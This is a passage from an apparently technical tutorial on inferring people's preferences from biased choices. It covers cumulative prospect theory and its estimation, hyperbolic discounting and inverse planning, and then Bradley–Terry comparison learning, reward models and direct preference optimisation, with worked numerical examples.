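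Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, infer the set from behaviour, extending earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues. In the simplest version, the analyst knows the person's costs and starts with every possible assignment of probabilities to events. The analyst assumes that the person chose the action with the lowest worst-case cost, so each observed action rules some of these assignments out. The remaining region contains the person's true set. The method does not assume a particular curve, so it can recover forms of caution the analyst did not anticipate. A second version also estimates the costs, and allows for error by making lower-risk actions exponentially more likely, much as Bradley–Terry does with rewards. Singh and colleagues tried it on ten people in a driving simulator.

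The two approaches overlap. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that conditional value at risk, and every other measure that distorts cumulative probabilities, is a CPT value with suitable weighting functions and a straight-line value function. But *Submodular risk measures* (2026) explains that such a measure is coherent only if its distortion function is concave. The curve can then bend only one way, which rules out the S-shapes of Prelec and of Tversky and Kahneman. Modelling someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets therefore requires CPT. For example, the owner who averages over the worst half of cases would insure the laptop but pay nothing for a 1% chance of winning $1,000, since the worst half contains no wins.

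Coherent measures also leave out loss aversion, as Kunisetty and Ghosh (2026) point out in *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory*. Under the condition about certain costs, an extra $20 cost always adds exactly $20 to the risk, so there can be no special point at which gains turn into losses.

### What the modeller has to supply

CPT needs a list of outcomes for each option. When the options are too complicated to list by hand, the analyst can simulate them, sort the results from best to worst, and give each one a weight according to its rank. Tung and colleagues simulate each manoeuvre 50 times, which is too few for very rare events. A collision with a true probability of 0.5% would be missing from all 50 runs 78% of the time, and the weighting function can't exaggerate a risk that isn't on the list. If the collision occurred in one run, the model would treat it as a 2% risk before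 applying any distortion.

The model should use the probabilities the person had in mind when choosing. In a driving experiment, Kwon and colleagues described the risk that a light would turn red as a 5% chance, as 19 of the previous 380 cars, or without any figure. When no figure is given, the analyst has to guess what people believed. If they thought the risk was 13% and weighted it accurately, an analyst who assumes they believed 5% will wrongly conclude that they distorted the probability.

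The reference point is the hardest to supply, because the theory doesn't determine it. Tversky and Kahneman assume that people frame a choice before they evaluate it, and say that no formal theory of framing is available. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, note that the reference point can come from past rewards or from expectations about the future. The laptop owner's limit of $26 applies if they see the premium as a loss. If the policy renews automatically and they consider the premium already spent, cancelling offers a 99% chance of a small gain and a 1% chance of a large loss. With the same parameters, the owner would then keep the policy at any price up to about $67.

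## Fitting the distortion to people's choices

The 1992 parameters describe a small group of graduate students. To find out how other people weigh a 1% risk, an analyst has to offer them gambles, record their choices, and search for the parameters that best fit those choices. Software makes the search easy, but the estimates can look precise and mean little if the analyst picked the wrong gambles or made the wrong assumption about error.

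### Choosing the gambles

In a simple design, people choose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. If someone prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $35 but would rather have a certain $40, the gamble is worth about $37 to them. The 1992 parameters produce this value with a weight of 0.42 and a value function exponent of 0.88. But an undistorted weight of 0.5 and an exponent of about 0.70 produce the same value. Changing the prize doesn't distinguish the two versions, because both value a 50% chance of any prize at about 37% of that prize.

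Changing the probability does help, because the first version values a 5% chance of $100 at about $10 and the second at about $1.40. The analyst should therefore keep the prize fixed while varying its probability from very low to very high. If the results will be applied to risks of one in a thousand, some gambles should use probabilities that small.

This is still not enough if the weighting curve is very flexible. When a gamble pays one prize or nothing, halving the exponent and taking the square root of every weight leaves the gamble's value in dollars unchanged. A two-parameter version of Prelec's curve, which can move up and down as well as bend, allows this change. Gambles with two prizes can distinguish the two explanations. With the 1992 parameters, an even chance of $100 or $40 is worth about $64 before the change and about $75 after it.

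Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, used simulations to test how much the choice of gambles matters. Half of the simulated people had curved utility and weighted probabilities accurately, and the other half had straight-line utility and distorted weights. Each person valued 50 gambles. Cueva then chose between the two explanations using cross-validation, which fits each model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. Cross-validation correctly identified distorted weighting 97% of the time when the gambles' probabilities ranged from 10% to 90%, but only 49% of the time when they ranged from 32% to 42%. Prelec's one-parameter curve leaves a probability of about 37% unchanged whatever the value of γ, so γ has almost no effect on choices in the narrower range. When the prizes were too similar, cross-validation correctly identified curved utility only 56% of the time.

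### Fitting, recovering and predicting

The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood. For any set of parameters, the model gives a probability for each choice the person made. A computer adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and searches for the parameters with the highest total.

One person rarely makes enough choices to give stable estimates. Hierarchical methods assume that people's parameters come from a shared distribution, and estimate the distribution and the individuals together. This pulls the estimates for someone who made few or erratic choices towards the group. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, found that the hierarchical method made individual estimates significantly more reliable. The Bayesian version also gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, and Vieider's guide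 *Bayesian Estimation of Decision Models* explains how to fit such models in R and Stan. But someone who really is unusual will look more ordinary than they are. Hierarchical methods also can't make up for gambles that reveal little about a parameter.

Before recruiting anyone, the analyst can check whether the planned gambles give accurate estimates by trying them on simulated people with known parameters. If the estimates for simulated people with γ = 0.61 range from 0.4 to 0.9, the design needs better gambles. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* warns that some parameter values are easier to recover than others, so the test should cover the whole plausible range.

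After fitting the model, the analyst should use it to predict choices held out of the fitting, and compare its predictions with those of expected utility. To predict how new people will behave, the analyst should hold out whole people, not just some of each person's choices. But good predictions don't prove that the model is right. In Cueva's narrow designs, noise made the true model's estimates vary so much that a wrong model with more stable estimates often predicted better. Cueva recommends minimum description length, which penalises a model more heavily the wider the range of datasets it could have fitted. This method picked the true model at least 94% of the time in every design.

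### Parameters that stand in for one another

*Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2011) showed that CPT can produce loss aversion without λ, the parameter meant to represent it, when the analyst estimates separate exponents for gains and losses. Suppose λ is 1, which should mean no loss aversion, but the exponent is 0.70 for gains and 0.88 for losses. A $100 loss then counts about 2.25 times as much as a $100 gain, as it does with equal exponents and the 1992 value of λ. The ratio is about 2.0 at $50 and 2.6 at $200, so the two versions would be hard to distinguish in an experiment with stakes in this range.

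In that example, λ also depends on the currency unit. The same preferences give λ = 1 in dollars but about 0.44 in cents. The simplest remedy is to use the same exponent for gains and losses, as the 1992 estimates do. An analyst who needs separate exponents should include much smaller stakes, because the ratio falls to 1.5 at $10 and to 1 at $1.

The weighting curve can also explain choices that would otherwise be attributed to λ. Pachur and Kellen (2013), in *Modeling Gain-Loss Asymmetries in Risky Choice*, fitted ten versions of CPT to choices between 138 pairs of gambles. In the standard version, the median λ was 1.40. But the version that best balanced fit and simplicity had the same value function for gains and losses and gave more weight to the probabilities of losses. An adviser who wants to remove distorted probabilities but respect loss aversion would treat the same person differently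 under the two versions.

The confusion is worse when participants accept or reject one gamble at a time, because a general habit of refusing then looks like loss aversion. *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains* reports that the two are so highly correlated in this task that neither can be estimated well for an individual. Offering two gambles at a time, with the riskier one sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, keeps that habit from being mistaken for loss aversion.

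A larger rationality parameter, β, can offset a smaller exponent. With an exponent of 0.88, the values of $100 and $50 differ by about 26. With an exponent of 0.5, they differ by only 2.9, so β must be about nine times as large to predict the same probability of choosing the $100. *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne) warns that strong correlations between parameters make them harder to estimate and interpret. We therefore can't learn much about which of two people is more consistent by comparing their βs unless their exponents are similar.

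### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

The Bradley–Terry formula adds a further problem when it is applied to differences in utility, even with accurate probabilities. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, use a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. Utility is x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where x is the amount of money and a higher ω means more risk aversion. With β = 1, the formula gives these probabilities of choosing the gamble:

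| ω | Gamble's worth in certain dollars | Chance of gambling, using utility differences | Chance of gambling, using dollar differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $6.90 | 87% | 87% |
| **0.75** | $1.93 | 22% | 4% |
| **2** | $1.11 | 33% | 2% |
| **10** | $1.01 | 48% | 2% |

A person with ω = 10 considers the gamble barely better than a certain $1, but the formula predicts that they take it almost half the time. At that level of risk aversion, the utility of $1 is −0.11, and the utilities of $5 and $60 are almost zero. The expected utilities of the two options differ by only 0.1, which is small compared with the random error. Using the difference in dollar values avoids this problem, as the last column shows.

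The problem makes the estimates ambiguous. Someone who gambles a third of the time could have ω = 2 or about 0.32. If the analyst fixes β at 1, the predicted chance of gambling never falls below 22%, so a person who always refuses would get an estimated ω of about 0.75, however cautious they are.

Apesteguia and Ballester found signs of this in data on 253 people. The standard method put average risk aversion at 0.66, compared with 0.75 for a method without the problem. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87 respectively. Their alternative, the random parameter model, assumes that a person's risk aversion varies from one choice to the next. The person gambles whenever their risk aversion is below the level at which the two options are equally good, here about 0.19, so a higher average always means less gambling.

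Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, instead divides the utility difference by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst possible outcomes. In the example, the sure $5 is then better by 18% of the gap at ω = 0.75, by 71% at ω = 2, and by 90% at ω = 10, so the predicted chance of choosing it rises with risk aversion, as it should. Wilcox notes that replacing expected utility with CPT doesn't remove the original problem. Apesteguia and Ballester object that his solution can fail when the gambles have more than three possible outcomes between them.

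Others think the criticism goes too far. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, point out that a very cautious person may have good reason to be almost indifferent between two gambles with the same worst outcome, so more risk aversion shouldn't always strengthen the preference for the safer one. They also reanalysed the data that Apesteguia and Ballester used, and found that giving everyone the same β squeezed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. Estimating β separately for each person mostly brought the estimates into line with those of other methods. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, reach a similar conclusion from simulations, and recommend letting the size of the error vary between groups of tasks whose utilities are on different scales.

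The safest course is to estimate β for each person and then plot the predicted chance of gambling against risk aversion. If the line turns upwards within the range of the estimates, the analyst should change the error model. Using dollar values is an easy fix for choices between a gamble and a sure amount, but Keffert and Schweizer show that it can fail with this utility function when both options are risky.

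### How well the theory describes people

The choice patterns behind prospect theory are fairly robust. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. With the countries combined, they replicated the results for 16 of the 17 questions. Within individual countries, 247 of 304 possible effects were statistically significant and in the original direction. But 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and replication rates for individual questions ranged from 15% to 100%. The direction of the biases was therefore more consistent than their size, so an analyst who uses parameters from older studies may overcorrect.

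The 1979 questions provide little evidence about rank dependence, the 1992 theory's assumption that an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the others. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this assumption in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. They measured how much of one prize in a three-prize gamble people would give up to increase another. They then changed the third prize to alter the ranking without changing the probabilities.

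For example, suppose three prizes have chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, from best to worst. With the 1992 parameters, the middle prize has a weight of 0.16. If the top prize shrinks below the middle one, the former middle prize becomes the best and its weight rises to 0.32. The weight of the worst prize stays the same, so people should now give up about twice as much of the worst prize to increase the new top prize by a dollar. Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no such change. They also found that people don't weight probabilities accurately, so a nearly straight weighting curve can't explain the result.

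Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* that the design encouraged shortcuts. The third prize was the same in both options, so participants could ignore it, and their choices would then show no rank dependence even if their preferences were rank-dependent. The objection is reasonable, but people may take the same shortcut outside the laboratory. In *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022), Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger again found no rank dependence. The dispute doesn't affect the laptop, which either breaks or survives, because the 1979 and 1992 theories treat a single possible loss in the same way. It matters for a robot manoeuvre with dozens of possible outcomes, so an analyst should test for rank dependence there before relying on it.

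The best model also differs from person to person. Cueva refitted earlier data on 179 people who had each valued 50 gambles. Fitting their valuations required some distortion of probabilities for 88% to 96% of them, depending on the method of comparing models. The full four-parameter version of CPT was best for 78 people under cross-validation but only 15 under minimum description length. The evidence that most of these people distorted probabilities is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact form of any one person's distortion.

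Losses are especially difficult to study because experimenters usually give participants money first and then let them lose some of it. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that most of their participants behaved as if they considered only the net payment. Someone who receives $50 and loses $20 may see a gain of $30. A low estimate of λ from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the person would be little bothered by losing their own money.

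### Rare events learned from experience

Participants in all these experiments were told the probabilities, but drivers mostly learn how often a light turns red by driving past it. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations. Some participants read a description of each gamble, while others pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes before making one real choice. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32 points. Of those who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. The samplers behaved as if they gave the rare loss less weight than its probability warranted, which is the opposite of what the standard weighting curve predicts.

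Reliance on small samples is the largest cause of this *description–experience gap*, according to *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which covered more than 70,000 choices. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 5% chance of a loss has a 70% chance of never seeing the loss. A gap remained even when sampling error was almost absent, so people may also weigh experienced probabilities differently from described ones. The review found signs of this in choices between a risky option and a safe one.

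A bias model can give worse estimates than no bias model if it corrects in the wrong direction. Suppose a driver who has rarely seen a delay treats a 5% risk of one as 2%, and considers the risk just worth taking to save two minutes. If only time matters to the driver, the delay must be as bad as losing 2/0.02 = 100 minutes. An analyst who assumes the driver weights the risk accurately would calculate 2/0.05 = 40 minutes. An analyst who applies the 1992 curve for losses would give the 5% risk a weight of 0.11 and get about 18 minutes, which is even further from 100.

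Reversing the curve for everyone who learns by experience isn't safe either. In the movement task described in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, most participants did seem to underweight small probabilities, with an average γ of 1.51. But when Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig (2016) accounted for the outcomes people had actually sampled, they found that choices from experience responded less to probabilities than choices from descriptions did, which means the curve is flatter rather than reversed. A driver can underestimate the chance of a rare delay because they have hardly ever seen one, and still give too much weight to the few they have seen. The analyst should therefore record what each person has experienced, use those frequencies as the starting probabilities, and only then estimate how the person distorts them.

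## Encoding impatience, false beliefs and short-sighted planning

People misjudge more than probabilities. Someone may buy a gym membership and never go, or drive across town to a shop that closed last month. An analyst can write these biases into a choice model too, but because the person takes a series of actions, the model also has to describe how they plan.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The standard model of impatience, exponential discounting, multiplies a reward t days away by d^t, where the discount factor d is slightly below 1. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt) instead, and a larger k means more impatience. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 today,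 so the person takes the $100. From a month away, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait, but changes their mind when the 30th day arrives. An exponential discounter would not change their mind, because each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

A person may or may not foresee that they will change their mind. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising a day later has a reward of −16, and the benefits the day after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. A day later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A *naive* planner joins, expecting to exercise, and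 then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this and doesn't join. A *resolute* planner joins and sticks to the plan. All three have the same reward function and k, so the analyst can't interpret their behaviour without considering how they plan.

### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues apply this to people walking across a small map to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but turns off at a donut shop on the way. A model that assumes she has no bias can only explain her walk as an error, because if she wanted a donut, another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

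A naive hyperbolic discounter might well walk this way. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while the café is worth 4 on arrival and 4 more one step later. With k = 1, the options look like this:

| Destination | Steps from start | Value at the start | Value at the farther donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearer donut shop** | 4 | 0.67 | |
| **Farther donut shop** | 5 | 0.52 | 6.00 |
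| **Café, direct route** | 7 | 0.94 | 2.33 |
| **Café, long way round** | 9 | 0.76 | |

Without discounting, Alice and Beth both value the café at 8 and a donut at 2. Alice sets off for the café because it has the highest discounted value at the start, 0.94, but she gives in to temptation at the door of a donut shop on the way. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows that the direct route would end in a donut, so it is worth only 0.52 to her, and she takes the long way round. If that route were two steps longer, its value would fall to 0.64 and she would go to the nearer donut shop.

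The model calculates the value of taking action a in state s, when that moment is t steps away, as

EU(s, a, t) = r(s, a)/(1 + kt) + E[EU(s′, a′, t + 1)]

where E is an average over what might happen next, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(β × EU), with t = 0. Alice predicts a′ using a delay of t + 1, as if her later self will be as patient about nearby donuts as she is now. Beth predicts it using a delay of 0, which is how she will actually choose.

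To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues run the model for many combinations of reward function, beliefs, k, β and type of planner. They first treat every combination in the chosen ranges as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to favour those that make the observed walk more probable. From Alice's walk, they infer that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut.

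### Adding false beliefs

Another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she wanted noodles, but the noodle shop on her route was closed, so she settled for the café. To allow for this, the model represents a person's beliefs as probabilities over possible states of the world, updates them when the person sees something new, and evaluates actions using those beliefs instead of the facts.

Beliefs and preferences then have to be inferred together. If Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, the most plausible explanation for her walk is that she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether she likes them. If an analyst can find out what she knew, perhaps by checking whether she had walked past the shop that morning, they can rule out one of these explanations without any modelling.

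*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a paper deadline and then misses it. A model that allows only random error can't distinguish the obvious explanation, that the student underestimated how long the paper would take, from the possibility that the student overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

### Checking the model against human judges

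Evans and colleagues tested whether people explain such walks in the same way. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without being given this background. The model and the participants agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

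In the third experiment, a walker chose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people, 27 (54%) judged that the walker preferred the café, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The 54% isn't directly comparable with the model's 0.59, because if every person had been 59% confident in the café, all of them would have chosen it. Still, the result shows that many people don't assume that the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

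The larger problem is that Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences that could show who is right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. Human judges also use information that the model lacks. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read stories about sharing food and inferred a stronger desire for the food when eating it took more effort, as such models predict. But those inferences also depended on how close the characters' relationship was.

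### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Impatience and false beliefs are two of many ways in which planning can go wrong. Chan and colleagues organise such biases around the Bellman equation, which describes ideal planning:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + d·V(s′)]

The value of a state, V(s), comes from its best action. For each action, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, and averages over the possible next states according to their probabilities. A computer starts with a guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Each bias changes one part:

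| Bias | Part changed | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Random error** | max | An average that favours better actions, more strongly as β rises |
| **Illusion of control** | P | Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| **Optimism or pessimism** | P | P × e^(ω(r + d·V)), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| **Prospect-style valuation** | r | log(1 + r) for gains, −c × log(1 + \|r\|) for losses |
| **Caring only about the peak** | r + d·V | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
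| **Short-sightedness** | d, or the number of repetitions | A smaller d, or only h repetitions |
| **Hyperbolic discounting** | r + d·V | (r + V)/(1 + kV) |

In the tower task, the unstable tower had a 20% chance of earning 105 points. With mild pessimism (ω = −0.01), a person treats this as an 8% chance, so the tower seems worth about 8 points and the stable tower's 20 points look much better. With mild optimism (ω = 0.01), the person treats it as a 42% chance. In this model the distortion depends on how good the outcome is, whereas CPT's weighting curves depend on its probability and rank.

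The prospect-style entry is much simpler than CPT. It has loss aversion but no probability weighting, and it applies to the reward at each step instead of the total.

The hyperbolic entry doesn't fully replace the model of Evans and colleagues either. Under this formula, a person choosing between $100 and $110 a day later takes the $100 if k is above 1/1,100, whether the choice is today or a month away. They never change their mind, so the formula can't explain Alice. Modelling her requires tracking how far away each reward is, as Evans and colleagues do.

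### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias and measured how well a learner could infer their rewards when given an exact model of the bias. In small random environments, every bias except prospect-style valuation had some strength at which the learner inferred rewards better than it did from perfectly rational people. With 30 observed actions, optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative.

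Perfectly rational people with different preferences may act the same way. If one of them always chooses θ points over nothing, this shows only that θ is positive. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes the points 73% of the time if θ = 1 and 88% if θ = 2, so their error rate reveals θ to a learner that knows β. Short-sightedness can also reveal preferences. In one small grid world, a far-sighted person walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second reward is worth 0 or 1. A short-sighted person goes to the second reward only if it is worth 1, so their choice reveals its value.

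The driving simulation indicates how large the effect is. The learner started with a 25% probability on each of four possible reward functions, which differed only in how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed. Chan and colleagues measured log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the learner finally assigns to the true reward function. A log loss of 1.386 is no better than the initial guess.

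| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.690 | 50% |
| **5** | 0.824 | 44% |
| **7** | 1.383 | 25% |

Only the drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. Each step was a tenth of a second, so even the most far-sighted drivers looked less than a second ahead. The simulation shows that short-sightedness can be informative, but it gives little evidence of how informative real drivers are.

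The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a large one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the small reward can't be much worse than the large one, and watching the same walk again will make it more confident. Inference can therefore leave the learner with a worse estimate than it started with. The random environments had 64 possible reward functions, so the initial guess has a log loss of ln 64, or 4.16. A learner that ends up assigning the true reward function a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9.

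Even the right bias model may not reveal what an adviser needs to know. The naive gym member joins because joining seems worth 1, and goes home because exercising seems worth −1. Another person might enjoy owning the membership card, so that joining is worth 1, and dislike exercise, so that it is worth −1 with no later benefit. With the same discounting, this person behaves identically at every step. An adviser who ignores impatience should get the first person to the gym and leave the second at home. Skalse and Abate prove that such a pair exists in nearly every environment where episodes end, even with unlimited data. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the learner a short list of candidate rewards, and Evans and colleagues by allowing rewards only at restaurants. In practice, an analyst needs outside knowledge about what people could plausibly want, as well as a model of the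 bias.

### Short-sighted planning in real people

Recent work has begun to apply these ideas to real behaviour. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several planners, each of which looks a different number of steps ahead. It then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The table shows how often different models predicted the person's next action in episodes held out of the fitting:

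| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited planning** | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| **One limited planning depth** | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| **Depth varies with the situation** | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| **Copies actions, no reward function** | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight clearly improved predictions of people's actions, but copying those actions directly predicted them better still. A reward function is therefore useful only if the analyst wants to know what people prefer or how they would act in a new setting. The bias model changed the inferred rewards surprisingly little. Its rewards correlated with those inferred under unlimited planning at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Training the same varying-depth model again gave correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planning assumption altered the inferred preferences only slightly more than retraining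 did.

Models with limited planning have also made good predictions in other studies. Kim and colleagues note that in the Google Maps study, a model that planned ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one that planned without a limit. Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, found that models with limited planning matched or beat noisy rationality in three tasks, including predicting human chess moves, and that the inferred limits tracked players' skill. But better predictions don't prove that the inferred preferences are more accurate.

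All these models also assume that people keep behaving the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues, among others, assume a fixed policy. After a week of unplanned donuts, Alice might start taking Beth's route the next week, and an analyst who pooled the two weeks would misread her preferences.

### Measuring impatience

Economists often use a simpler model of impatience, which multiplies a reward t months away by b × d^t, where b is below 1 for people who give extra weight to the present. Someone with b = 0.70 and d = 0.95 and someone with b = 0.95 and d = 0.70 both multiply next month's reward by 0.665, so choices between now and next month can't distinguish them. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that even when richer data determine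 both numbers in principle, analysts can usually estimate their product well but not each number separately.

They suggest looking for reversals directly. In a choice between a reward one month away and another two months away, the first person multiplies the later reward by 0.95 relative to the earlier one, and the second by 0.70. Another sign is a willingness to go to some trouble or expense to restrict one's own future choices, as Beth does by walking further. But only people who foresee their change of mind will do this, so its absence doesn't show that someone is patient.

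Impatience can also be confused with the shape of the utility function. If someone is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in a year, they discount the later payment by half if utility is proportional to money, but by only 29% if utility is the square root of money. In *I Choose For You* (2026), participants chose for themselves and for someone else. A direct comparison of the choices suggested that more people were more impatient for themselves than for others, but estimates from a model with parameters for both risk aversion and discounting contradicted this. Some risky choices are therefore worth including in the questionnaire, to measure the curvature of the utility function separately.

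A questionnaire may still fail to predict what people do with real money. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) describes an experiment in which some pawnshop borrowers could choose a loan with regular payments. The researchers asked hypothetical questions comparing a payment tomorrow with one in a month, and a payment in three months with one in four. They classified borrowers as present-biased if they were more impatient about the first pair. This classification didn't predict who chose regular payments or explain who benefited from them. Perhaps present bias wasn't the reason, or the questions measured it badly. An analyst who used k from such a survey to interpret the borrowers' loans would be relying on a link that the experiment didn't find.

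## Learning from comparisons without a bias model

Every bias model so far has needed something that choices alone don't supply, such as a reference point, a list of outcomes or a guess at how far ahead someone plans. Comparison learning needs none of these. The analyst gives each option a score and adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible.

### Fitting the scores

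The analyst starts by collecting pairs of options and recording which one a person preferred. The scores then come from maximum likelihood, as the CPT parameters did. With β at 1 in the Bradley–Terry model, this means minimising the negative log-likelihood,

−Σ ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

which has one term for each comparison. If the scores gave the winner a 90% chance, the term is 0.11. If they gave it a 10% chance, the term is 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

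Holding β at 1 fixes the scale of the scores but not their zero point. To fix that, the analyst can set one option's score to zero, or make the parameters sum to zero, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) do in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. When there are too many options to score individually, the score can be a weighted sum of features, such as a reply's length and its number of errors. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, as Liu and colleagues point out.

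Next, the analyst checks how well the scores predict held-out comparisons. Good predictions don't show that people's judgements are sound, because the held-out comparisons come from the same people with the same biases. The analyst can then use the scores to pick the best option from a list or to train a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

### When no set of scores fits

Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B 70% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds, 7 to 3 and 3 to 2, to get 3.5 to 1, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.25.

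Now suppose that A in fact beats C only 45% of the time. If people judged each pair 100 times, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 33 points. The best the model can do is this:

| Comparison | Observed | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 70% | 58% |
| **B over C** | 60% | 48% |
| **A over C** | 45% | 57% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 12 points, and more data won't reduce the error. The fitted scores also put C above B, although people preferred B when comparing the two directly. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks options by total wins, and C has 95 to B's 90. If the analyst had never asked people to compare A and C, the model would have ranked B above C. So when the model doesn't fit, the ranking can depend on which pairs the analyst included.

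These preferences are *intransitive* because people prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. One possible cause is that people notice different things in different pairs. For example, each reply from A to C might be slightly more accurate and less friendly than the one before. Between neighbours, the difference in accuracy is too small to notice, so people choose the friendlier reply. Between A and C the difference is obvious, so they choose the more accurate one. This is a context effect, because the value of a reply depends on what it is compared with, while the model assumes that each reply has the same score in every comparison.

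Pooling different people's comparisons can also produce a circle, even if each person is consistent. If a third of them rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No single set of scores can represent this group, though a separate set for each third would fit perfectly.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

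Nobody can compare every answer a chatbot might give, so developers train a reward model to generalise from the answers people did compare. Liu and colleagues describe the usual method. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise the negative log-likelihood above. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to maximise

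average reward − β_DPO × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability for a reference model, usually the chatbot before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. Without this penalty, the chatbot may learn to give odd answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

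*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the policy that maximises the expression above:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β_DPO) / Z(x)

This policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

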